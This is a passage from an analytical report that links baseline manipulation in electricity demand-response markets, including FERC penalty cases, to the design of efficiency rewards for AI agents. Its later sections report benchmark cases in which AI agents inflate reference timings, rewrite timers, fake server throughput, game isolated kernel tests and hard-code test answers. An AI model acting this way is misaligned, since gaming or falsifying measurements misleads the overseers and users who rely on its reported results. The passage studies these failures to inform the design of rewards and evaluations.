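Chen and Kleit also describe a way to inflate a baseline without wasting any electricity. A shipyard makes steel on Mondays and Tuesdays, using 100 MWh an hour, and assembles ships on the other weekdays, using 60. If it offers reductions at a low price from Wednesday to Friday, PJM accepts the offers and leaves those days out of the baseline. The baseline is then 100 MWh an hour, and the shipyard is paid for reducing its use by 40 MWh an hour while following its normal schedule. This costs the owner almost nothing, so it is profitable at nearly any rebate.

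Weather creates similar opportunities. After several hot days a participant's baseline is high, and if the temperature then drops, the participant can offer a reduction that the weather has already made. Wholesale prices are usually low on these cooler days, so someone who responds only to prices would be less likely to make an offer. Chen and Kleit treat offers on these days as a sign of manipulation and report that these offers became more common as participants gained experience. But managers may also learn that turning down the air conditioning causes fewer complaints on cooler days, which would explain some of the increase without manipulation.

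The incentive later became stronger. During the study, PJM paid participants the wholesale price minus the generation and transmission parts of their retail rate. From April 2012 it paid the full wholesale price, under an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets. With a wholesale price of $100 per MWh and a deduction of $70, the payment for each MWh of reduction, real or manufactured, rose from $30 to $100.

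### Enforcement in New England

In 2007, New England's grid operator calculated baselines from the last ten days without an event, however long ago those days were. Chen and Kleit explain that some participants offered reductions at a low price on most days, so only a few high-use summer days set their baselines. Their baselines then stayed high almost all year.

Some participants also had their own generators, which they had run regularly before joining. The programme measured what a customer took from the grid, so switching off a generator looked the same as using more power. Suppose a mill uses 20 MW and normally generates 15 MW itself. If it stops its generator on the days that set the baseline, it draws 20 MW from the grid. When it restarts the generator, it draws 5 MW, and the programme pays for a 15 MW reduction even though the mill's consumption has not changed.

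In July 2012, FERC ordered four parties in Maine to answer allegations that they had manipulated this market: the Rumford and Lincoln paper mills, the consulting firm Competitive Energy Services (CES), and its managing member, Richard Silkman. According to Day Pitney, a law firm, FERC's enforcement staff alleged that they had fraudulently inflated the daily consumption figures that set the baseline. The proposed civil penalties totaled nearly $26.5 million, and the parties would also have had to repay the money they had received.

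FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012) directed Silkman to explain why he had not violated its rules while acting for CES. Bangor Daily News' *FERC claims Lincoln Paper manipulated energy market, seeks $4.4M in penalties* (2012) reported that he allegedly advised the Rumford mill to generate less of its own power. According to FERC, the conduct cost New England's electricity customers more than $3.3 million, of which CES received $166,841.

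FERC's staff called the Lincoln case "particularly problematic" because senior managers had devised and carried out the scheme, the Portland Press Herald reported. A scheme planned by senior managers avoids the conflict between a plant manager's own bonus and the company's income from credits.

On 29 August 2013, FERC found that Lincoln and CES had violated its ban on market manipulation, in separate orders both titled *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013). In its later court petition against Lincoln, FERC (2013) stated that the mill had set up a false baseline and collected money for reductions it "neither intended to provide nor actually provided". Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) gives the amounts.

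| Party | Civil penalty | Repayment, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Paper and Tissue | $5,000,000 | $379,016 |
| Competitive Energy Services | $7,500,000 | $166,841 |
| Richard Silkman, personally | $1,250,000 | – |

If Lincoln had risked only having to repay the money, inflating the baseline would have been worthwhile at almost any chance of getting caught, ignoring the cost of the extra electricity. With the $5 million penalty added, it would have been worthwhile only if that chance was below about 7%. Such a penalty deters only those who expect it before they start.

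CES denied the charges, and a representative said the firm would fight them and the fines in federal court, according to Mainebiz's *Portland energy firm to challenge steep FERC fines*. On 2 December 2013, FERC asked a federal court in Massachusetts to affirm the penalties, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Petitions District Court to Affirm Penalties in ISO-NE Demand Response Cases* (2013). The petitions were still pending when Judge Douglas Woodlock issued his *Memorandum and Order Regarding Motions to Dismiss* (2016). The findings against Lincoln, CES and Silkman are therefore those of the regulator that investigated them, and all three contested the findings in court.

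Other customers settled with FERC, and Muthirayan and colleagues cite a July 2013 report on two such settlements as evidence that customers have deliberately inflated their baselines. Wang and Tang mention a case in which customers switched on all the lights in a stadium during the day to improve their chances of a large rebate. That is hard to explain as ordinary use, but a paper mill's generator stops for many legitimate reasons, so evidence of its managers' intent matters much more.

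### Letting customers state their own baseline

In *When it comes to Demand Response, is FERC its Own Worst Enemy?* (2009), Bushnell, Hobbs and Wolak argue that moral hazard and adverse selection make paid reductions in electricity use less reliable than power from generators. They recommend treating consumers and producers alike in the wholesale market. Under the usual rules, a customer with an inflated baseline is paid if the operator calls an event and otherwise loses only the cost of the electricity she wasted.

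Muthirayan and colleagues propose a scheme in which customers who overstate their baselines can also lose money. Before an event, each customer states how much she intends to use, and the operator then calls on some customers at random. Those it calls earn a reward for each kWh they use below their stated baseline, while the others pay a penalty for each kWh they use below theirs.

Let $e$ be the retail price of electricity, $r$ the reward per kWh, and $\alpha$ the chance that the operator calls on a given customer. Suppose she overstates her baseline by 1 kWh. If the operator calls on her, she earns an extra $r$. If it doesn't, she must either pay the penalty on the missing kWh or waste 1 kWh to match her statement. The penalty is at least as high as the retail price, so wasting the kWh is no more expensive, and she loses $e$. Overstating therefore doesn't pay on average if

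$$\alpha\, r \le (1-\alpha)\, e, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \alpha \le \frac{e}{r+e}.$$

Understating doesn't help her either, because she would lose $r$ on each kWh she left out whenever the operator called on her, and gain nothing when it didn't.

In the example with electricity at $0.15 per kWh, the reward has to be $1.15 per kWh to persuade the most reluctant customers. The operator may then call on each customer in at most 11.5% of events. At that rate, overstating her baseline by 1 kWh gains a customer 13.3 cents on average and costs her the same amount. If the operator called on her in 20% of events, she would gain 23 cents and lose 12, so she would state the highest baseline the rules allowed. A higher penalty would not help, because she can always avoid it by wasting electricity at the retail price, so the operator has to call on her less often.

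That makes the scheme expensive. Cutting 100 kWh takes 20 customers who each give up 5 kWh, but each customer has an 11.5% chance of being called, so the operator has to recruit about 173. Muthirayan and colleagues put the average cost at $1.51 per kWh cut, compared with a theoretical minimum of about $0.71. In a more elaborate version, customers also state how much they value their electricity. The operator groups them by these statements and calls on the cheapest customers in the chosen group. Each customer's reward depends on what the others said, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays the runner-up's bid. This lowers the average cost to $0.84 per kWh.

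The proof shows that overstating never earns the customer more than telling the truth, but at the 11.5% limit it earns exactly as much. The cheapest design therefore gives the customer no financial reason either to lie or to be honest. An operator who wanted a margin of safety would have to call on each customer less often and recruit more of them.

The proof also assumes that customers act alone, know exactly how much electricity they will use, and get no benefit from using more. The last assumption matters most. More realistically, a customer who can freely choose how much to use will normally stop when another kWh is worth about as much to her as its price. A little extra cooling on a hot afternoon is therefore worth almost what she pays for it. If she overstates her baseline slightly, she loses little by using the extra electricity when the operator doesn't call on her, and she earns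 the full reward when it does. She therefore gains from a small overstatement even if the operator rarely calls on her.

Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, allow for this kind of customer and for uncertainty about her use. They claim that self-reporting avoids baseline inflation, but their formal analysis shows only that the scheme limits it. Their penalty applies to use above or below the stated baseline, but they waive it within a range around the baseline so that joining remains worthwhile for people who can't predict their use precisely. In one example, the operator needs 10 kWh from customers who can each give up 0.5 kWh, and calls on each of them a tenth of the time. It recruits ten groups of 20 and picks one group at random for each event.

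Wang and Tang object that requiring customers to state a baseline may discourage them from joining, and that the simplified assumptions don't fit real programmes. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues acknowledge that people may tire of reporting or not know their own baseline. They reply that events are rare and that they expect energy-management software to make the forecasts in future. That reply is more convincing for a paper mill with an energy manager than for a household.

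## Theory: which efficiency bonuses could teach an AI agent to inflate

A factory owner who inflates her baseline has worked out that doing so is profitable, but training could lead an AI agent to do the same without any such calculation. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Developers run the agent through many episodes, each a complete attempt at a task, and add up the rewards in each episode to get its return, usually counting later rewards slightly less. The training program then adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high returns more likely. If an agent happens to waste electricity and a high return follows, training makes the waste more likely, whether or not the agent has a concept of a baseline.

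### The baseline inside the training method

Reinforcement learning has its own "baseline", which an agent can't profit from raising. Many training methods subtract from each return the amount the agent would usually get from the same situation. The result is called the advantage, and *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) describes it as a guide to which actions training should encourage.

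Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions with returns of 10 and 6. Subtracting the average, 8, leaves +2 and −2, so training strengthens the first action and weakens the second. If the subtracted number were 12, the results would be −2 and −6. Training would then push against both actions, but harder against the second, and since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the first would still gain. On average, the adjustment is exactly the same:

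$$\sum_a b(s)\,\nabla \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $b(s)$ is the subtracted number, and $\nabla$ is the rate of change as training adjusts the policy. The baseline of a payment scheme is different because it is part of the reward, so raising it raises the return.

### Four ways to reward frugality

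Developers can choose among several efficiency bonuses to encourage an agent to use less time, energy or computation. The last column of the table follows from the formulas, not from experiments.

| Bonus | Reward for efficiency | How the agent could raise the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost term | minus the cost of what it uses | There is no baseline |
| Savings against a fixed outside baseline | baseline − use | It can't, unless it can choose which baseline applies |
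| Speed-up score | reference time ÷ new time | By slowing the reference program, if it can reach it |
| Savings against its own past use | last period's use − this period's use | By using more in the earlier period |

A plain cost term is like charging polluters instead of paying them to pollute less, and it avoids baseline inflation for the same reason. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one on Atari video games in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*. Their standard agent decides what to do 12 times a second. They let a second agent hold each action for up to eight times as long and charged it a fixed amount $c$ for every decision. To set $c$ for each game, they divided a fully trained standard agent's score by the number of decisions it had made, so an agent that played exactly like it would net zero.

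The agent penalized for each decision made 3.6 decisions a second on average and scored higher than the standard agent in 75% of the 46 games, though in the worst case it scored 30% lower. It could not reduce the penalty per decision, $c$, because the researchers calculated $c$ from another agent's record. If they had used the agent's own record, it could have halved $c$ by making twice as many decisions for the same score during measurement. This is an inference, since they didn't test it.

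A cost term can also teach an agent to quit early. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and a job takes 30 steps but earns only 20 on completion, an agent scores higher by giving up immediately. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues warn that an agent running a power grid might learn to crash the system early to stop accumulating negative rewards. This is a failure, like a firm closing down to escape a tax, but it is not baseline inflation.

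### A baseline fixed from outside

Developers often measure an agent's resource use against a baseline, rather than penalising all of it, because some tasks need more than others. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Constrained Beam Search for Parameter Optimization of Paper Drying*, trained an agent to arrange the modules of a simulated paper dryer and set their air temperature. Drying takes more energy when the machine runs faster, so penalising all energy use would penalise the agent for being given a fast machine. Before training, they ran a conventional optimiser to find the lowest energy use at each speed for one fixed arrangement of modules. The agent's reward was the baseline for its speed minus the energy it used, minus a further 1,000 if the paper was still damp at the end.

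The agent's actions in a given run did not affect the baseline, so the reward ranked its choices just as a plain cost would have. The baseline played the same role as the lump sum $pB$ for a firm that cannot influence $B$. It was also hard to beat. When the trained agent took its preferred action at each step, it used more energy than the baseline on average. When it searched over many possible sequences of actions, it saved an average of 15.9 kilojoules per square metre, less than 2% of the baseline.

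The researchers set the machine speed, which matters because the savings found by the search ranged from 10.0 kilojoules at one middling speed to 26.6 at the slowest. An agent that could pick its own speed would therefore earn most by running slowly, without drying any given batch more efficiently. It would be choosing the job with the easiest baseline, as the workshop owner did when she chose the three-year average. Preventing the agent from editing the baseline doesn't prevent this.

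Learn to Run a Power Network, a competition started by the French grid operator RTE, uses a "do nothing" controller as its outside baseline. Contestants' agents reroute power through a simulated grid, and an agent that takes no action scores zero. Because the simulator replays recorded data on generation and demand, the organisers can run the "do nothing" controller on the same days as the contestant's agent, whose actions cannot affect that run.

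The baseline can still be easy to beat. In the small grid that Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues used, the "do nothing" controller kept the power on for the full week in only 3 of 20 scenarios. A mediocre agent could therefore beat it in most scenarios, though it couldn't make the baseline any easier to beat.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues trained their own agents on a different reward, which works out to the share of generated power that reaches consumers. The reference level is total generation, which the agent can raise by routing power through lines that lose more. But if consumers need 97 units and generation rises from 100 to 103 to cover the extra losses, the reward falls from 0.97 to 0.94. An agent's influence over the reference level is dangerous only if raising it adds more to the reward than the waste takes away.

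### Speed-up scores

An agent scored on speed-up can raise its score by slowing the reference program. Suppose the reference program takes 10 seconds and the agent writes one that takes 5, for a score of 2. The agent could double its score by making its own program run in 2.5 seconds, or by making the reference take 20. Slowing the reference may require only an added delay in its code, or a background process that occupies the processor while it runs.

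A better programmer gains more from slowing the reference. Each second added to the reference raises the score by 1 divided by the new program's running time, which is 0.2 for a 5-second program and 2 for a half-second one. When the reward is a difference, as with energy savings, each extra unit of baseline raises it by the same amount for everyone.

One advantage of a ratio is that the agent gains nothing by slowing the whole machine. If both programs take twice as long, the score goes from 10 ÷ 5 to 20 ÷ 10, which is still 2, whereas a reward for seconds saved would double from 5 to 10. To inflate a ratio, the agent has to slow the reference program without slowing its own, which makes the tampering easier to spot.

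If the developer times the reference beforehand, on a machine the agent can't reach, the speed-up score is measured against a fixed outside baseline. The agent might still be able to tamper with the timing of its own program, but that would not be baseline inflation, just as tampering with this year's meter would not be. These are deductions from the formula, and only tests can show whether agents act on these incentives.

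### Savings against the agent's own past use

Suppose a job needs 100 units a period, and the agent's reward is last period's use minus this period's use. The agent alternates between using 150 units and 100. If the scheme rewards reductions and ignores increases, every cycle earns 50. If it also penalizes increases at the same rate, each cycle earns nothing, because the rewards and penalties cancel, as they do under a factory's rolling baseline. The total reward over $T$ periods is then $x_0 - x_T$, where $x_t$ is the use in period $t$.

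The table compares five agents over six periods at a price of 1 per unit.

| Level before the scheme | Use in the six periods | Total use | Reward if only reductions pay | Reward if increases are charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 throughout | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 150 and 100 in turn | 750 | 150 | 0 |
| 150 | 100 throughout | 600 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 90 throughout | 540 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 five times, then 90 | 590 | 10 | 10 |

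If a scheme pays only for reductions, the agent that wastes 150 units earns 15 times as much as the one that makes a real and lasting cut. Charging for increases removes that reward. The agent can then gain only by inflating its starting level, as the third row shows, and a developer can remove that incentive too by setting the starting level herself.

The charge for increases has to match the payment for reductions. If it is only 80% as large, each cycle still earns 10, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely. A penalty on every unit used would help, but in this example it would have to exceed 0.2 per unit, because each cycle wastes 50 units to earn 10.

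Charging for increases also has a drawback, shown in the last two rows. A cut made at the start earns no more than the same cut made in the final period, although it saves five times as much again over the scheme, so an agent trained on this reward has no reason to economise until the end.

### Spilled dirt and circling bicycles

AI textbooks use a cleaning robot to illustrate the same flaw. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that if designers measure success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of a later edition, the robot dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and starts again. Both are thought experiments. The dirt corresponds to the extra 50 units, and the measure leaves out increases because it counts only the dirt removed.

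The later chapter's remedy is to reward the clean floor itself, for example with one point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps minus a penalty for electricity. Like a plain cost term, this reward depends on the level rather than the change. However, according to the 1995 footnote, it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt.

An AI agent can learn in training to earn reward by repeating a loop without making progress, even when nobody designed it to look for one. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture by Klassen (2016), cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The experiment involved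 no baseline, so it isn't a case of baseline inflation.

Klassen explains the standard solution, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Developers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. In a simplified version of the bicycle problem, the agent loses 1 point for each step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back together earn it 1 point. If it can repeat this without limit, it can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

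Ng, Harada and Russell's method gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. Moving backwards now costs 3, so the forward-and-back loop loses 2. The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The proof rests on the fact that shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays best. The same identity holds for any policy, so policies that are nearly optimal stay nearly optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising the full set of changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies the same.

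A scheme that charges for increases at the same rate it pays for reductions is potential-based shaping, apart from small details. If the potential is minus the latest period's use, $\Phi = -x$, then without discounting the added reward for each period is $x_{t-1} - x_t$, which is the payment in the example. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on robot locomotion, draws the same distinction between rewarding the current level and rewarding improvement.

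The theorem is of limited help to a developer who wants frugality. Without discounting, it requires the potential of the end state to be zero. Moving from the last period to the end state therefore gives the agent a further $x_T$, which brings the total bonus to $x_0$ whether the agent inflates or saves during the scheme. Shaping guarantees that the best policy doesn't change, whereas an efficiency bonus is meant to change it. To make an agent economise, the developer has to make the underlying reward depend on resource use, through a plain cost term or a fixed outside baseline, and can use shaping only to help the agent learn faster.

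### When training would reinforce padding

Even a badly designed bonus doesn't teach an agent to pad its use (waste resources so that a later saving looks larger) unless training connects the waste to the later bonus. Suppose use in a first task sets the baseline for a second. Each unit used lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, and each unit saved against the baseline raises it by 1. If the agent wastes 50 units in the first task, it loses 5 there and gains 50 in the second.

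If both tasks belong to one episode, the padding adds 45 to the return and training reinforces it. If each task is its own episode, the padding lowers the first return by 5, so training discourages it. The second return rises by 50, but training credits that gain to actions in the second episode, which didn't cause it. Orenstein and colleagues define the return this way, as a sum that stops when the episode ends, and so do Chen and colleagues.

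Even within one episode, the bonus must come soon enough for the agent to learn to pad. With the 1% discount per step that Chen and colleagues use, 50 units of reward are worth less than the 5 lost by padding once the delay exceeds about 229 steps. The agent must also pad by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

Separate episodes don't give complete protection, because developers also choose between versions of an agent. Chen and colleagues keep the version with the highest average return over the last 100 episodes, which is harmless with their fixed baseline. But suppose the baseline were the agent's use in the previous episode and the agent were rewarded only for reductions. A version that alternated between using 150 and 100 would receive an average of 25 per episode before costs, and one that always used 100 would receive nothing. Choosing by average return would favour the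 first version, although no single episode had taught it to pad. Selection can therefore keep a padding agent that arises by accident, though it can't create one.

The nearest real case to a reward based on an agent's own past is in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. Tian and Yang (2026) trained a small language model to write programs that train machine-learning models. The programs take different amounts of time to run, so they penalized the agent for that time. The penalty per minute is an estimate, based on the agent's stored earlier results, of how much score the agent could have gained in a minute. With the same time budget, this agent beat one trained without the penalty by an average of 19.2% on a set of machine-learning competitions.

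In principle, the agent could lower the penalty on its time by first producing poor results. If the penalty is 0.02 per minute, a program that scores 0.8 in ten minutes nets 0.6. If earlier programs had earned half as much per minute, the penalty would be 0.01 and the same program would net 0.7.

But Tian and Yang's method estimates the rate from the best of the stored results, not the average, so a few bad programs would barely change it. The lowest-year rule for factories has the same strength, since one year without inflation is enough to hold the baseline down. The bad programs would also earn low rewards. Tian and Yang report no padding, and theory gives little reason to expect any under their design.

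### An agent that knows about the bonus

An agent built on a language model can read its instructions and plan, so it might pad its use even if training never reinforced padding. Suppose a company tells such an agent that it will earn a bonus next week for each unit it uses below this week's average. The agent then has the same incentive as the firm that expects a pollution subsidy and emits more beforehand.

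The agent would need to know the rule before the reference period ended and be inclined to pursue the bonus, perhaps because earlier training had rewarded it for other kinds of high scores. It would also have to act consistently across separate sessions. Notes passed between sessions would make this possible but may not be necessary, because an agent that starts each session with the same instructions could reach the same conclusion each time.

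Splitting the work into separate episodes offers no protection against this kind of agent. Hiding the rule would help only until the agent worked it out from its past payments. Taking the baseline from records made before anyone announced the bonus would protect against both routes, since neither training nor planning can change past consumption.

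## Tests of AI agents scored on speed-ups and savings

Researchers have often tested AI agents on making programs faster but rarely on saving resources against a baseline, so most of the evidence concerns speed-up scores. An agent can raise these scores dishonestly by slowing the reference or falsifying its own time.

### Slowing the reference

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as agents on a sealed computer without internet access. Each agent could run commands and edit files and had 15 minutes per task. The instructions told it to complete the task and did not mention cheating or monitoring. The tasks came in four families of six steps each. In the performance family, the agent times a program with a supplied script, finds the slow part, rewrites it, and later reports how fast the new version runs.

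Thaman left scoring scripts and leftover answer files within the agent's reach, as many public benchmarks do. Software logged every command and flagged runs in which the agent edited a protected script, copied hidden answers, skipped required steps or took some other shortcut. A separate grader then recomputed the results. In the performance tasks it counted only its own timings, so an agent would gain nothing by slowing the reference. The rates below show how often an agent took a shortcut that looked available, not how often the shortcut raised its score.

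| Model | All standard tasks | Performance tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 5.5% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 14.5% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 15.8% | 22.3% |

The seven models with the highest shortcut rates took shortcuts most often in the performance family, though the gap to the next family was usually less than a percentage point. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts, but an honest solution required a median of 23 commands and file operations instead of 12. Every model took more shortcuts on the harder versions.

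The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek's developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took shortcuts about 23 times as often. This is consistent with the idea that training on rewards can teach an agent to chase scores, but all of the models' later training differed, so the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. It also doesn't show that R1-Zero learned any of these particular shortcuts in training.

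The rates are limited evidence about inflated references for two reasons. First, they combine six kinds of shortcut, most of them unrelated to timing. Tampering, which includes editing a benchmark script, made up 19% of cases, but Thaman gives no count of the runs in which an agent changed a reference time. Second, the lowest rates are hard to reconcile with the stated sample. Each model was tested on ten instances of each family with six steps each, or 60 scored steps per family, so a single shortcut in the performance family would produce a rate of 1.7%. DeepSeek-V3's 0.7% on those tasks must come from runs that the description leaves out, or from something other than a simple proportion. This hardly affects the comparison between 0.7% and 15.8%, but the ranking of the models with the lowest rates means little. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

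In the paper's most vivid illustration of an inflated baseline, a user asks an agent to make a matrix-multiplication program four times as fast. The agent reads the timing script, cuts the number of repeated runs from ten to two, adds a constant 50 milliseconds to the baseline time, and barely changes the program. It reports a speed-up of 5.1, of which 4.7 came from changing the benchmark. Thaman describes the excerpts of the agents' reasoning as verbatim in the main text, but the appendix containing this one calls them "synthetic reconstructions" of patterns that recurred across runs. Without the original log, it is safer to treat the numbers as invented.

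The figures are at least consistent with each other. If the original program took 13.5 milliseconds and the new one takes 12.5, the true speed-up is 1.08. Adding 50 milliseconds to the reference time raises the measured speed-up to 63.5 ÷ 12.5, or 5.1, which is 4.7 times the true figure. The extra 50 milliseconds account for the whole increase, because repeating the test fewer times makes the result noisier but doesn't raise it on average. The trick inflates the score this much only because the program is so short. On a program that takes ten seconds, the same 50 milliseconds would raise the score by half a percent.

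Thaman also found that, among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the flagged runs included an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was a sensible way to save effort. Investigators of a refrigerant plant seldom have comparable evidence. But the other 28% of runs gave no rationale, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its actions.

### Falsifying the agent's own time

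Reports of agents tampering with clocks go back at least to 2025. That June, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, published "Recent frontier models are reward hacking". It reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, had rewritten the timer to always show a fast result. Thaman saw similar attempts to improve measured performance in the benchmark's performance tasks.

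*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), a study by researchers in Tübingen, provides more systematic evidence. Each agent received a powerful graphics processor, a small language model and two hours to set up a server that would run the model as fast as possible. The score was the speed-up over a plain version written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The researchers fixed this baseline, so the agents could not slow it down, but the agents could control how their own servers responded to the timing program. The instructions prohibited tampering with the evaluation or substituting another model, and the server had to answer at least 95% as many multiple-choice questions correctly as the PyTorch version.

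The researchers ran 15 combinations of model and agent software on four kinds of workload, three times each, or 180 runs in all. An AI judge inspected every run and flagged 11, or 6.1%, for breaking the rules. The judge was fairly reliable, since people who checked 50 runs found no wrongly flagged runs and one violation it had missed. The rules also banned practices such as returning prepared text or using a smaller model, so at most 11 runs involved falsified timing, not counting any the judge missed.

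In one case, a server built by GPT-5.3 Codex reported generating 118 million tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Another agent's ordinary server generated about 64 tokens a second on the same workload. The judge concluded from the server's code and the agent's transcript that the agent had subverted the measurement. The server still passed the quality check, answering 122 of 500 questions correctly against a threshold of 121.6. The threshold was low because the unmodified model answered only 128 correctly. Guessing at random among ten options would get about 50 right.

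A single run like this can ruin a ranking. Judging by the other measurements, the PyTorch version probably took around 35 milliseconds per token, so the falsified server's reported time of 6.4 nanoseconds implied a speed-up of about five million. If the judge had accepted this result, the agent's overall score, which combines all four workloads, would have risen from 4.86 to well over 100, when the best score any agent achieved was 8.08. A speed-up score rises without limit as the measured time approaches zero, while doubling the reference time only doubles it.

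Two other agents, running GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2, independently found a subtler trick on a workload that measured how long the server took to begin its reply. Their servers immediately sent a single blank character and only then started to read the question. The measured time was under 3 milliseconds, although reading such long questions normally takes hundreds. A real answer followed, so the replies passed the quality check. One agent described the plan in its transcript, and the other named the trick in a code comment. Like the internal messages in an electricity-market case, these records are good evidence that the fast times were deliberate.

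In the main test, these agents could have scored well without cheating. Ordinary configurations of standard software ran several times faster than the PyTorch version, and 117 of the 180 runs passed both the quality check and the judge. More time did not make the results more honest. Three Claude models were given one, two, four and eight hours, and the two stronger ones scored slightly lower when they had more than two hours. *INFERENCEBENCH* attributes this partly to more failed runs, including some that the judge flagged for reward hacking.

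The instructions may matter too. When one general sentence replaced the list of permitted techniques, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in two of 12 runs, too few to show that the shorter instructions were responsible.

### Fast in the test, slow in use

A reported speed-up can also be false when the timing and the reference are both accurate. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written code for graphics processors that ran ten to a hundred times faster than common PyTorch versions. Outside users reran some of the code and found that it was much slower than claimed. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation, and it corrected its claims. The flaw had let some programs pass the correctness check even though they were fast only because they skipped part of the work.

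*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. An appendix describes an earlier experiment with 43 tasks. In each, an agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Over 100 rounds of changes, the agent saw only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the finished kernel into a complete program for training a neural network and measured whether training went faster, a result the agent never saw.

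Across three models and several versions of the agent, 73.8% of the optimisations made the kernel faster in the isolated test but brought no gain in training or failed there altogether. For the standard agent, the rate was 70.5% with GPT-5.1 Codex, 81.0% with Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between success rates in the isolated test and in training grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten rounds to 57.8 after 100.

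Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, but their definition does not require that an agent exploited anything. For example, if a kernel takes up 1% of a training program's time and an agent legitimately makes it twice as fast, training time falls by only 0.5%. Ordinary variation between timings could easily hide a gain that small, and the kernel would then count as a hack even though the agent did what it was asked to do.

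The researchers also describe edits that are harder to excuse, such as turning off calculations that training needs or writing code that handles only the sizes used in the test. Their 73.8% figure counts these together with honest improvements that were too small to matter. In carbon-market terms, it is a rate of over-crediting, and baseline inflation would explain at most part of it.

The main experiment in *SpecBench* tests whether programs work correctly, not how fast they run, but one case shows how cheating can survive even if nobody trains an agent to cheat. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. It wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the tests it could see and 43% of a hidden set. It also wrote a fake that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests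 and none of the hidden ones. The software that managed the search kept the fake because it had the higher visible score. Selection could preserve a habit of padding baselines in the same way. Such deliberate exploits were rare, however, and most of the failing programs had parts that did not work together.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a similar kernel test on agents that had rewritten their own code. Over eight days, one agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent, and the system adopted a rewrite only if it scored better than the current version on data the research agent could not see. It adopted seven. The researchers then compared the original agent, an intermediate version, the final version and an agent their own engineers had developed. The test used 38 pairings of a kernel with a training program, none of which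 had influenced which rewrites were adopted.

A pairing counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself, but in training either lost over half of that speed-up or crashed. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the intermediate version, 32% for the final one and 39% for the engineers' agent.

With 38 pairings, these percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The three-case difference between the final version and the engineers' agent could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is more persuasive, but it comes from a single self-improvement run, and Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to know which rewrites caused it. One plausible cause is a reminder, added to every request for code, that hidden data would decide the score.

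The rule that at least half of the speed-up must survive may also be too strict. If the training figure measures the whole program, a kernel that takes up a tenth of the running time and becomes three times as fast would speed up training by only 7%. That kernel would count as reward hacking even though the improvement is real. Both kernel studies come from Weco AI, which develops the agents it tested. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because the second used a different model, 20 rounds instead of 100, and another threshold.

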